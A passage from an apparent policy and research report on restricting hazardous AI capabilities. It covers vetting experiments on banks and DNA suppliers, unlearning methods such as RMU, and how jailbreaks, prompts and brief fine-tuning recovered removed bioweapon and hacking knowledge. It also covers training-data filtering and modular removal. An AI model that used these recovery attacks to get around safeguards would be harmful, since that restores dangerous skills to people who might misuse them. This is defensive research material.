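| Low-risk customer, international sample | 11.5 |
| Customer with signs of corruption, international sample | 11.3 |
| Customer with signs of terrorist financing, international sample | 18.5 |

The US result looks better than it is, because 77.3% of inquiries in the US sample got no answer, compared with 49.3% in the international one. Among the US firms that did reply, 41.5% asked for no documents. Some of the silent firms may have been quietly turning down a suspicious customer, so the researchers sent them a harmless question about whether they were still in business. More than nine in ten didn't answer that either, which suggests that most of the silence was not a response to suspicion.

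Firms in the tax havens of Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never offered an anonymous company, despite the havens' reputation for secrecy. Rich countries had pressed the havens to regulate these firms, while the United States did not license its own. Only 10 of the 1,722 firms in the US sample asked for notarised documents. Cost is unlikely to explain why US firms checked so little, since firms in poorer countries did better.

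Signs of corruption made almost no difference to a customer's chances of getting an anonymous company, while signs of terrorist financing made getting one harder but far from impossible. Telling firms about the international rule did not make them more likely to follow it overall, although *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) found that firms in tax havens did respond to mentions of international law. American firms responded more to mentions of their own tax authority, which reduced the share of inquiries that led to an anonymous offer from 11.1% to 7.6%.

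The researchers never bought a company, so some firms might have asked for documents before completing the sale. The experiment measures only what firms were willing to offer a stranger by email, but a criminal would choose between firms at that stage.

A repeat in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement, although many countries had tightened their laws in the meantime. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, report that 10% of inquiries led to an anonymous offer, compared with 8.7% the first time. They call the comparison tentative because the two lists of firms differed.

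### Banks and criminal money

Banks are under much stricter supervision than company-formation firms. International rules call for a "risk-based approach", in which banks examine risky customers more closely than ordinary ones. For a second experiment, the researchers set up 12 real shell companies in places with different reputations and tried to open accounts for them. They contacted 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries (ICIJ, *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, 2021). Signs of terrorist financing led to more refusals and more unanswered requests. Otherwise, banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk customers (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, *Banking bad?*, 2024).

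Greed doesn't explain this, because it made no difference to the banks either whether a company expected to earn $500,000 or $30 million a year. The researchers think that banks may just follow routines. About a third of the replies that asked for documents didn't specify that they had to identify the real owner, so a representative's passport would have been enough. An AI company that processes thousands of applications could easily do the same, collecting the right documents from everyone without asking whether a particular application makes sense.

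Critics of the banking rules often cite how little criminal money the authorities intercept. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the researcher Ronald Pol's estimate that they intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that crime generates each year, or 0.1%. Compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion a year, a hundred times what the authorities intercept.

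The 0.1% figure is rough because criminal income has to be estimated, and it may be the wrong measure of whether the rules work. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) argues that the rules work mainly by forcing criminals to move money in more expensive ways, which acts as a tax on crime even when nobody seizes any money. Ferwerda's *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* (2018) found that European officials and prosecutors disagree about the goal. Some want to reduce money laundering, others want to confiscate criminals' assets, and others want to comply with the FATF's recommendations.

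These objections are good reasons not to treat 0.1% as the success rate of customer checks, but the defenders have no better number. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) cites an official audit that found nobody knows how effective US efforts against illicit finance are, because agencies do not collect or assess the necessary information. Judge and Kashyap's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) describes the system as expensive and apparently far from effective, but concedes that its effects are hard to measure. AI companies' reports of banned accounts have a similar weakness, because they count the people who were caught but contain little information about how many got through or never tried.

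### Gene synthesis

Laboratories order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. A careful supplier compares the ordered sequence with a list of dangerous ones and finds out whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. The supplier can learn more from the sequence than most sellers can from an order, because few people need the genes of smallpox, while ordinary equipment such as a pipette has many uses.

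In the best-known test of these checks, a team at MIT got the FBI's approval to order DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped it. The customer used a false name, had no connection to influenza research and claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. Everyone involved acted legally, because no US law regulated DNA synthesis. Membership of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen their orders, made little difference, since 12 of the 13 members tested also shipped the DNA, according to DC Journal.

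Suppliers have little commercial reason to be stricter. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) points out that there is no known case of anyone building a biological weapon with synthetic DNA, and that the public benefits from screening while the supplier pays for it. Comparing sequences is cheap, but checking customers costs more because somebody has to look up their publications, employers and any sanctions against them. In a study IFP cites, this cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least as accurate. IFP also mentions a 2025 study of lax suppliers. The study's methods were hotly debated, but IFP says several unpublished studies, done with industry and government, support its general conclusion.

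Also in 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that the programs suppliers use to recognise dangerous sequences could not reliably detect one class of them. The team worked only on computers, and warned the programs' developers and the US government long before publication. Once repaired, the programs caught on average about 97% of the test sequences that were most likely to be functional. The researchers also used a form of structured access themselves, leaving the sensitive data out of the article and having an independent biosecurity organisation decide who could see it.

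That repair shows the industry fixing a fault after someone found it, but it concerns only the sequence check. A supplier with perfect software still has to decide whether a customer who orders something dangerous should get it. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) fund and develop such safeguards at the foundation Sentinel Bio. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, they say that AI agents may already have made many current screening procedures inadequate without further repairs. They remain optimistic, but admit that screening could prove less robust than they had hoped.

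The United States moved from voluntary screening towards enforcement on 5 November 2026. Under a new White House policy, anyone with federal funding for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must verify their customers, use screening software approved by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also run its own tests of suppliers and software instead of relying on their assurances. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

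The new US rules on synthetic DNA don't cover privately funded laboratories, and a later president could change them. Two bills before Congress could extend screening to the whole market. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy worries that NIST may lack the money for its new duties, but he calls the change real progress (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

Britain has made mandatory screening a priority, and the EU's planned Biotech Act includes it, but according to IFP neither had a mandate in force by June 2026. American rules may reach some foreign suppliers first. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects access to the US market to do more for worldwide screening than diplomacy might. IFP reports that one German supplier bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

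### Cloud computing

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which many developers rent from cloud companies. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that these companies should check customers who rent more than a threshold amount of computing power. The companies would verify these customers' identities, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. The government would set the threshold with industry and adjust it over time, so that ordinary customers would not notice the scheme. One aim was to close a gap in US export controls, which restricted selling advanced chips to China but not renting them.

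In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however little they rented, and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. A company with a good programme for detecting abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks.

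The Commerce Department took comments until the end of April 2024. In January 2025, before it had finished the rule, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty, but the older order behind the identity checks stayed in force. No final rule appears to have followed. Cloud computing therefore offers a design for customer checks but no evidence of how well they work. The design also addresses people who train their own models, whereas an AI access programme has to judge people who want to use a finished one.

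### What makes checks work better

The number of suppliers matters because a malicious customer needs only one to accept them. Suppose each supplier wrongly accepts such a customer 10% of the time, independently of the others. With three suppliers, the chance that at least one accepts the customer is about 27%. With 200, roughly the number of gene synthesis companies in the world, it is practically 100%. AI has an advantage here because only a few companies have models worth restricting.

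IFP argues that screening can deter malicious customers even if some suppliers don't do it, because a customer who doesn't know which suppliers screen orders risks an investigation with every attempt. IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden transmitter for finding stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one. In IFP's own model of gene synthesis, however, screening achieves little until more than half of the suppliers do it, which is why IFP wants a legal requirement. The deterrence argument applies to AI access only if a failed application has consequences beyond rejection, since applicants could otherwise keep trying.

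Suppliers could share lists of the customers they have refused. In the example above, if every supplier recognised a customer after one refusal, that customer's chance of success would stay at 10% however many suppliers there were. None of the experiments tested this. A customer could return under another name, and an honest customer misjudged by one company would be shut out everywhere. Under the new US policy on DNA, suspicious orders are reported to federal authorities such as the FBI, which can investigate before anyone draws conclusions. Three US agencies have urged AI companies to compare records of suspected distillers, but there appears to be no common list of people who were refused trusted access.

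Legal liability helps if it depends on the quality of the check. Several countries that regulated company-formation firms had near-perfect results in the first experiment. But banks have paid fines in the billions and still treated risky and ordinary customers much alike. David Lewis, then the FATF's executive secretary, complained in 2019 that checks too often become a "tick-box process". The DNA policy puts much of the pressure on the buyer. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so employers have a reason to supervise their staff.

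AI companies can withdraw an organisation's access, but no law seems to penalise them specifically for approving the wrong applicant. The directive that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 showed that the government can impose severe consequences after a safeguard fails, but it did not set a vetting standard that companies could meet to avoid them.

Finally, a regulator can test a check only by trying to get past it. Reputation and promises would have been misleading here, since firms in the United States were no stricter than those in the Cayman Islands, and members of the gene consortium accepted the MIT team's orders despite the consortium's promises. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium now has a programme that tests DNA suppliers' screening from the order onwards (EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*), and NIST is to do the same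 for the US government. AI companies already pay outsiders to attack their filters, but none appears to have published an equivalent test of its access programme, in which testers with invented careers and employers would apply for the stronger model and count how often they got it.

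## Can a dangerous skill be removed from a trained model?

If unlearning worked well, trusted access would depend much less on filters. A company could remove a dangerous skill from a copy of its model, offer the copy to the public and keep the original for vetted users. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed this arrangement in *The WMDP Benchmark*, with virologists and security professionals among those who would get the original.

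Most unlearning methods train the finished model further until it stops showing the skill. The model may then lack the knowledge, or it may still have it and have learned not to use it. An ordinary test can't distinguish these cases, because the model answers wrongly in both. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), unlearning should ideally withstand attempts to extract the knowledge, questions in a foreign language and light fine-tuning, but existing methods often fall short.

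### Telling removal from suppression

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal with the example of the World Health Organization, which was founded in 1948. Imagine a second model that learned from a world where the year was 1949. If unlearning removes the fact, nobody should be able to tell from the final weights which of the two worlds a model came from. In symbols,

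*I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0.

Here *Y* is the correct answer, *θ* stands for the weights after the original training, and *U* is the unlearning method. *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much information about the answer the weights contain after unlearning.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment. They choose facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them. Then they retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts and ask it about the rest. The retraining can't have taught the model the rest, so if it now answers correctly, that knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

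### RMU, step by step

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li and colleagues present a test of hazardous knowledge, WMDP, and an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). The published test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, hacking and chemistry. They cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need but leave out the most dangerous material, because publishing it would be a risk. The researchers held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive. One of their models scored about the same on these as on the published ones, both before and after unlearning, so the published questions seem to be a reasonable substitute.

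RMU needs two collections of text. The forget set, which represents what the model should lose, consists of biology papers as well as hacking material from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The retain set, which represents what the model should keep, consists of Wikipedia articles. Neither set contains the test questions.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer turns a token into a list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer uses. RMU changes the model so that hazardous text produces useless activations at one chosen layer. The first part of its loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

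*L*<sub>forget</sub> = E<sub>*x*</sub>[(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ‖*M*<sub>new</sub>(*t*) − *c* · *u*‖²].

In this formula, *x* is a text from the forget set, *n* is its number of tokens, and *t* is one of them. *M*<sub>new</sub>(*t*) is the token's activations in the model undergoing unlearning. The vector *u* is a fixed list of random numbers, scaled to length one, and *c* sets how far to push the activations in that direction. The squared double bars give the squared distance between the activations and *u* multiplied by *c*. Σ adds up these squared distances for all tokens, and E takes the average over all texts. The loss is therefore small when the activations for every hazardous token are near the same meaningless point.

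Used alone, this would ruin the model, so the second part penalises changes on harmless text:

*L*<sub>retain</sub> = E<sub>*x*</sub>[(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ‖*M*<sub>new</sub>(*t*) − *M*<sub>old</sub>(*t*)‖²].

Now *x* comes from the retain set, and *M*<sub>old</sub>(*t*) stands for the activations in the original model. The full loss is

*L* = *L*<sub>forget</sub> + *α* × *L*<sub>retain</sub>,

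where a larger *α* protects general ability more and removes less. Li and colleagues adjusted the weights in only three layers. They tried the method on three open-weight models:

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 63.7% → 31.2% | 75.3% → 30.7% | 74.8% → 34.0% |
| Hacking (WMDP) | 44.0% → 28.2% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.1% → 57.1% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 68.2% → 67.1% |
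| Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.33 → 7.10 | 7.65 → 7.59 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Guessing would give 25% on these multiple-choice tests, so the models lost most of their measured ability on hazardous topics. Their average general score fell little, but they lost much more in subjects close to the hazardous ones. Yi-34B fell from 57.2% to 22.3% on ordinary virology questions and from 84.0% to 46.0% on computer security. Unlearning a harmless subject can cause similar damage. When the researchers made Zephyr-7B unlearn law, its score in jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would justify the damage.

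In the first robustness tests, an automated jailbreak that needed fewer than 50 steps to work against the ordinary Yi-34B got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. But Li and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on the hacking texts restored the hacking knowledge in Mistral-7B, a related model, and they suspected that RMU might obscure knowledge more than remove it. Their experiment couldn't settle this, because the texts could have taught the model the material again.

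### How much knowledge came back

Deeb and Roger's test avoids that problem. They applied three unlearning methods, including RMU, to Meta's Llama 3 8B, using dates of historical events, general-knowledge questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. After retraining on the other facts, the unlearned models were at least 88% as accurate as the original model after the same retraining. That figure slightly overstates the recovery, since even a model that knew nothing would guess some answers correctly. For example, if the original scored 80% on four-way questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that about 83% of its accuracy above chance had returned.

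A fourth set of facts gave a different result. Deeb and Roger invented people and birth years, taught them to the model by fine-tuning, and then applied unlearning. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate stayed below 35%, close to what a model that had never seen them could achieve. So unlearning can do well on this test, but it did so only for facts the model had recently learned in fine-tuning, and dangerous knowledge usually comes from the original training.

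In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared unlearning with ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse. Their model, Zephyr-7B, originally scored 64.4% on hazardous biology. They tested RMU and Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which trains the model away from unwanted answers. They then fine-tuned each version on just ten examples that did not contain the removed knowledge.

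| Protection | Score with protection | Score after fine-tuning | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Ordinary safety training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

On this measure, RMU did worse than the refusal training it was supposed to improve on. NPO did better, but it had already lowered the model's general knowledge score by six points. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning and safety training share a basic weakness, since both mainly hide knowledge instead of removing it.

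RMU may do slightly more than hide knowledge. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) reversed its most visible effect and recovered much but not all of the hazardous knowledge. They concluded that RMU has a shallow mechanism that floods the model with junk and a deeper one that keeps some knowledge inaccessible even after the junk is gone. Restoring test scores also doesn't always make the model a useful assistant. Some of the jailbreaks by Łucki and colleagues got the RMU model to converse about hazardous topics again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

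Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight unlearning methods to make 65 models, nearly all by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct themselves, and tried eleven attacks on each. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six were tampering attacks, which changed the model's weights or internal activity. The table gives the scores on hazardous biology for the original model and four of the methods.

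| Version | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Tampering Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Every removal method that left the model usable failed under fine-tuning. Fine-tuning for at most 16 steps on no more than 128 examples restored more than 30 percentage points of performance on the removed skill. For six of the eight methods, a single step restored more than 25 points. Prompts alone restored far less.

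### Attempts to make removal last

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the last row of the table, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model's weights so that those attacks fail. It was the only method that largely withstood tampering in tests by Che and colleagues, but the resulting models often couldn't write fluent text, which makes their resistance much less impressive. Łucki and colleagues report that TAR stops some fine-tuning attacks and has no effect on others. Deeb and Roger broke a similar defence, representation noising, by searching more thoroughly for effective training settings.

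A variant that needs less computation aims to keep the skill removed even after the worst small change anyone could make to the model's weights. Training alternates between finding that change and correcting for it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that NPO combined with this technique matches TAR's robustness with far less computation. Given how TAR performed, matching it is a modest achievement unless the model also stays useful.

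Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, offer the most convincing reply to these failures. They first tested whether unlearning would last if the model's outputs no longer showed the skill at all. They trained a small model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, with Korean as the skill to remove, and a comparison model on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical. When they retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. Its weights still contained something useful for learning Korean, even though its outputs had shown no trace of the language.

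A model with fresh, random weights that imitated the English-only model relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Based on this result, Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to a model and then distilled it, training a fresh model on its outputs. The fresh model acquires the skills the unlearned model still displays but not the suppressed ones, because those don't appear in the outputs. This made the removal much more durable with all three unlearning methods they tried, including RMU. In some cases the fresh model was nearly as slow to relearn as one that had never seen the material. Distillation still depends on the quality of the unlearning, and where unlearning had damaged the wanted skills, the distilled model was worse too.

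Training a fresh model is expensive, so the researchers also tried a compromise in which they damage the unlearned model and then repair it by distillation:

*θ*<sub>damaged</sub> = (1 − *a*) × *θ*<sub>unlearned</sub> + *a* × *b* × *N*.

*N* is random noise, *b* sets its strength, and *a* sets how much of the old weights it replaces. Setting *a* to 0 changes nothing, and setting it to 1 leaves only noise. A larger *a* makes the removal last longer but makes the repair take more computing power. At the strongest setting, the result was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computing power. People had to label only 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted, whereas perfect filtering would require labels for all of it.

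For the largest models, 60–80% of a training run is still very expensive. But many developers already distil their models into versions that are cheaper to run, and unlearning first would add little to the cost of distillation. The precise figures come from tests on language and arithmetic with very small models. Lee and colleagues found that distilling after unlearning also made the unlearning more robust on WMDP, but nobody appears to have shown that this works on a model as capable as the ones companies now restrict.

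The 2026 papers report progress but no solution. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), it is still poorly understood why unlearned models recover so easily. *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) still runs its hazardous-knowledge tests on Zephyr-7B, a small model from 2023. Roland and colleagues removed capabilities in a way that resisted fine-tuning substantially better than unlearning did, but they had to plan for it before training by putting each capability in a removable part of the model.

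### Skills are harder to remove than facts

Even durable unlearning requires developers to know what to remove. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider privacy its most promising use, because a company that has to delete someone's personal data can identify the data. It is harder to specify all the knowledge behind a dangerous skill. A model that has lost a method for making a chemical may work it out again from the ordinary chemistry it still knows, or find another route to a harmful substance. This problem has grown as models have become better at reasoning, as Anthropic's Mythos-class models did in the virus-shell test.

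A developer could respond by removing more of the ordinary knowledge, but legitimate users need it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) criticises advocates of unlearning for assuming that they can target whole dual-use topics, such as synthetic biology. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats damage to harmless science as a central problem, because dangerous and harmless tasks share vocabulary and reasoning steps. Li and colleagues expect the damage to be greatest in computer security, where most knowledge serves both attack and defence. In biology, they see some mainly offensive knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, that a developer could remove with little damage.

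The tests have a similar limitation. WMDP's questions have single answers, and its developers acknowledge that a model may have memorised them. Deeb and Roger's experiment needs facts that are independent of one another, so it can't measure the removal of a skill such as programming. Lee and colleagues removed a simple skill, multiplication and division, while keeping addition and subtraction. That is much simpler than removing the ability to write exploits while keeping the ability to repair software, which a public version of Mythos would need.

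### Hosted models and open weights

When a company runs the model on its own computers, outsiders can't change the weights, and most of the attacks above are unavailable to them. The prompt attacks are a better guide to what they could do. Against representation rerouting, the best prompt attack tested by Che and colleagues raised the hazardous-biology score by only two points. Łucki and colleagues used prompts to raise the score of a model treated with RMU from 29.9% to 53.9%, but they designed those prompts with full access to the model. An outsider would have to find such prompts without that access or develop them on a similar open-weight model, and might also have to get them past the company's filters.

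Weak unlearning can still be useful as an extra layer of protection in a hosted model. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which brings back some of the risk that the removed skill will be restored. Li and colleagues suggest applying unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning, just before deployment. A company can also tamper with its own model to estimate how well the model would resist jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much of the removed skill as the best of five prompt attacks. On 60 models, it also recovered at least as much as a confidential attack from the UK AI Security Institute.

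It is less clear whether the extra layer is worth its drawbacks. A company would have to maintain separate weights for the public and for vetted users, and ordinary virology students would get a worse model. For Fable 5, Anthropic relies instead on filters, which are easier to correct. It could loosen its biology filter in August without changing the model, whereas a company that had removed too much knowledge from its model would have to redo the unlearning and test the model again.

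Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to restore a removed skill, and only one person has to succeed, because that person can publish the restored model for everyone else. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* points out that fine-tuning for a harmless, unrelated purpose can also undo unlearning, so an honest company that adapts a model to its own business might restore a dangerous skill by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes such failures largely to similarities in syntax rather than in subject, which would make them hard to predict from the topic of the new training data.

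According to Che and colleagues, Meta did not report any tampering tests before it released the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

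## Can a capability be left out of training or kept in a removable part?

Data filtering avoids the difficulties of unlearning because the model never trains on the dangerous material. It works only if the filter finds that material and the model can't learn the same skill from the remaining text.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on text filtered to remove dangerous biology. Their filter has two stages. The first flags documents that contain enough words from a list that another AI model compiled from biology papers. More than 90% of documents passed this stage and needed no further check. In the second stage, a small classifier trained partly on examples labelled by experts selects which flagged documents to remove. The classifier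 added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, between 8% and 10% of the total.

The researchers tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP, the benchmark that Li and colleagues built for their work on unlearning. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. They also made a version in which the model cannot compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

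Abilities unrelated to biology did not suffer. The researchers tested harmless biology with school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP, so the experiment doesn't measure how much help a virologist would lose.

The filtered models were much harder to retrain than models treated with unlearning. They withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of papers the filter was meant to remove, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge. But the longest attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and a well-funded group could afford far more computing time. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could partly restore the missing knowledge.

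Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, prevented this by disrupting how the model processes dangerous text. Combining it with filtering worked better than using either defence alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who could both fine-tune the model and supply the missing text.

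How much this weakness matters depends on what the attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper may not need a model to repeat it. But a model can still help that person a lot by explaining the paper, applying it to a new case and correcting their mistakes, and today's models often search for information themselves. The same weakness could be useful in a hosted service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter the model's training data, then connect the model to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher and a member of the public could then use the same model, and the company could correct or withdraw the database without retraining anything.

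*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a smaller effect. Filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data lowered the model's score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's score above chance. Scores on harmless tests didn't fall significantly. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the experiment can't show what filtering would do to a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues left the question of fine-tuning to later work.

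They also found it hard to build a good filter. The most accurate classifier they tested on artificial documents was a large model that followed written instructions. But when they added it to the real filter as a second check, the trained model's score on hazardous questions went up slightly instead of down. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

A more precise filter could preserve more useful knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, and achieves the same reduction in unwanted skills with less damage to wanted ones. This helps when a dangerous passage appears in an otherwise useful paper, but it helps less when the passage itself is both dangerous and useful.

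### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot used this approach to limit the hacking skills of a leading open-weight model. According to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data because it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the effect. The company had noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as its later training grew. It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks. Then it tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received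 the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to write a working exploit.

| Model | Exploit tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the model's improvement over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points).

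General programming skill probably accounts for much of the rest. To write an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the program does with unexpected input, run experiments and correct its mistakes over many steps. Ordinary programming tasks train all of this. Security material adds knowledge of particular techniques, some of which a capable model can discover for itself. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. Moonshot therefore kept the programming skill that makes the model useful, which includes much of what an attacker needs.

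Some evidence points against this explanation. NIST reported that in an earlier assessment, Kimi K3 got on average to step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models got to step 28.5. The Decoder links K3's weak results to a US official's allegation that Moonshot had trained it on the outputs of Claude Fable. Fable's filters block exploit writing, so its outputs would have taught K3 a lot about programming and little about attacks. If that is what happened, K3 did worse because its training data lacked material on attacks. But the allegation is unproven, and K3.1 Pro improved enormously even without the security material.

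Moonshot's test also isn't a full test of data filtering. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so the cuts could not remove anything K3 had already learned. Filtering from the beginning might have achieved more, but Moonshot would have had to decide which published code and security advice counts as dangerous, and programmers need much of it to write safe software.

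The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the released model on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) found that it matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June for vetted partners only, although neither model completed the hardest range. The result shows that the released model is still very capable at hacking despite the cuts, and anyone can now download it. AISI had no uncut version to compare it with, so the test doesn't measure the effect of the cuts.

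According to Maier, Moonshot aimed only to keep the open model behind closed ones that had been public for at least three months, and it argued that defenders also benefit from open access, for example when checking old code that rarely gets a security review. A company that wanted to withhold a capability from the public altogether, rather than delay its release, would need a much larger reduction than the one from 90.5% to 81%.

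### Putting a skill in a removable part

With filtering alone, a company would have to train a separate model for each group of users. The cheaper alternative is to train one model on everything but confine each dangerous subject to a part that the company can switch off.

During training, a computer calculates a gradient for each weight, which indicates how to change that weight to reduce the model's error on the current text. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to control which parts of a model learn from which text. In simplified form, each weight *w* changes as follows:

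*w*<sub>new</sub> = *w* − *η* × *m* × *g*.

Here *g* is the gradient and *η* sets the step size. The mask *m* depends on the text and is usually 1 or 0. If *m* is 0, that text doesn't change the weight.

Roland and colleagues built gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) on this idea. The method works in five steps:

1. The developer labels each piece of training text as general or as belonging to one dual-use field, such as virology.
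2. Each layer of the model gets a large core and one small module per field. In the main experiment, a module was a tenth as wide as the core.
3. General text always passes through the core and updates it. In a fifth of these batches, one randomly chosen module is also active and learns too, so that the core gets used to working with and without modules.
4. Virology text passes through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, but it updates the core only half the time. The other modules stay off.
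5. When somebody uses the finished model, the company switches on only the modules that this user may have.

The output of a layer is then

*h*<sub>out</sub> = *E*<sub>core</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>) + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *m*<sub>*i*</sub> × *E*<sub>*i*</sub>(*h*<sub>in</sub>),

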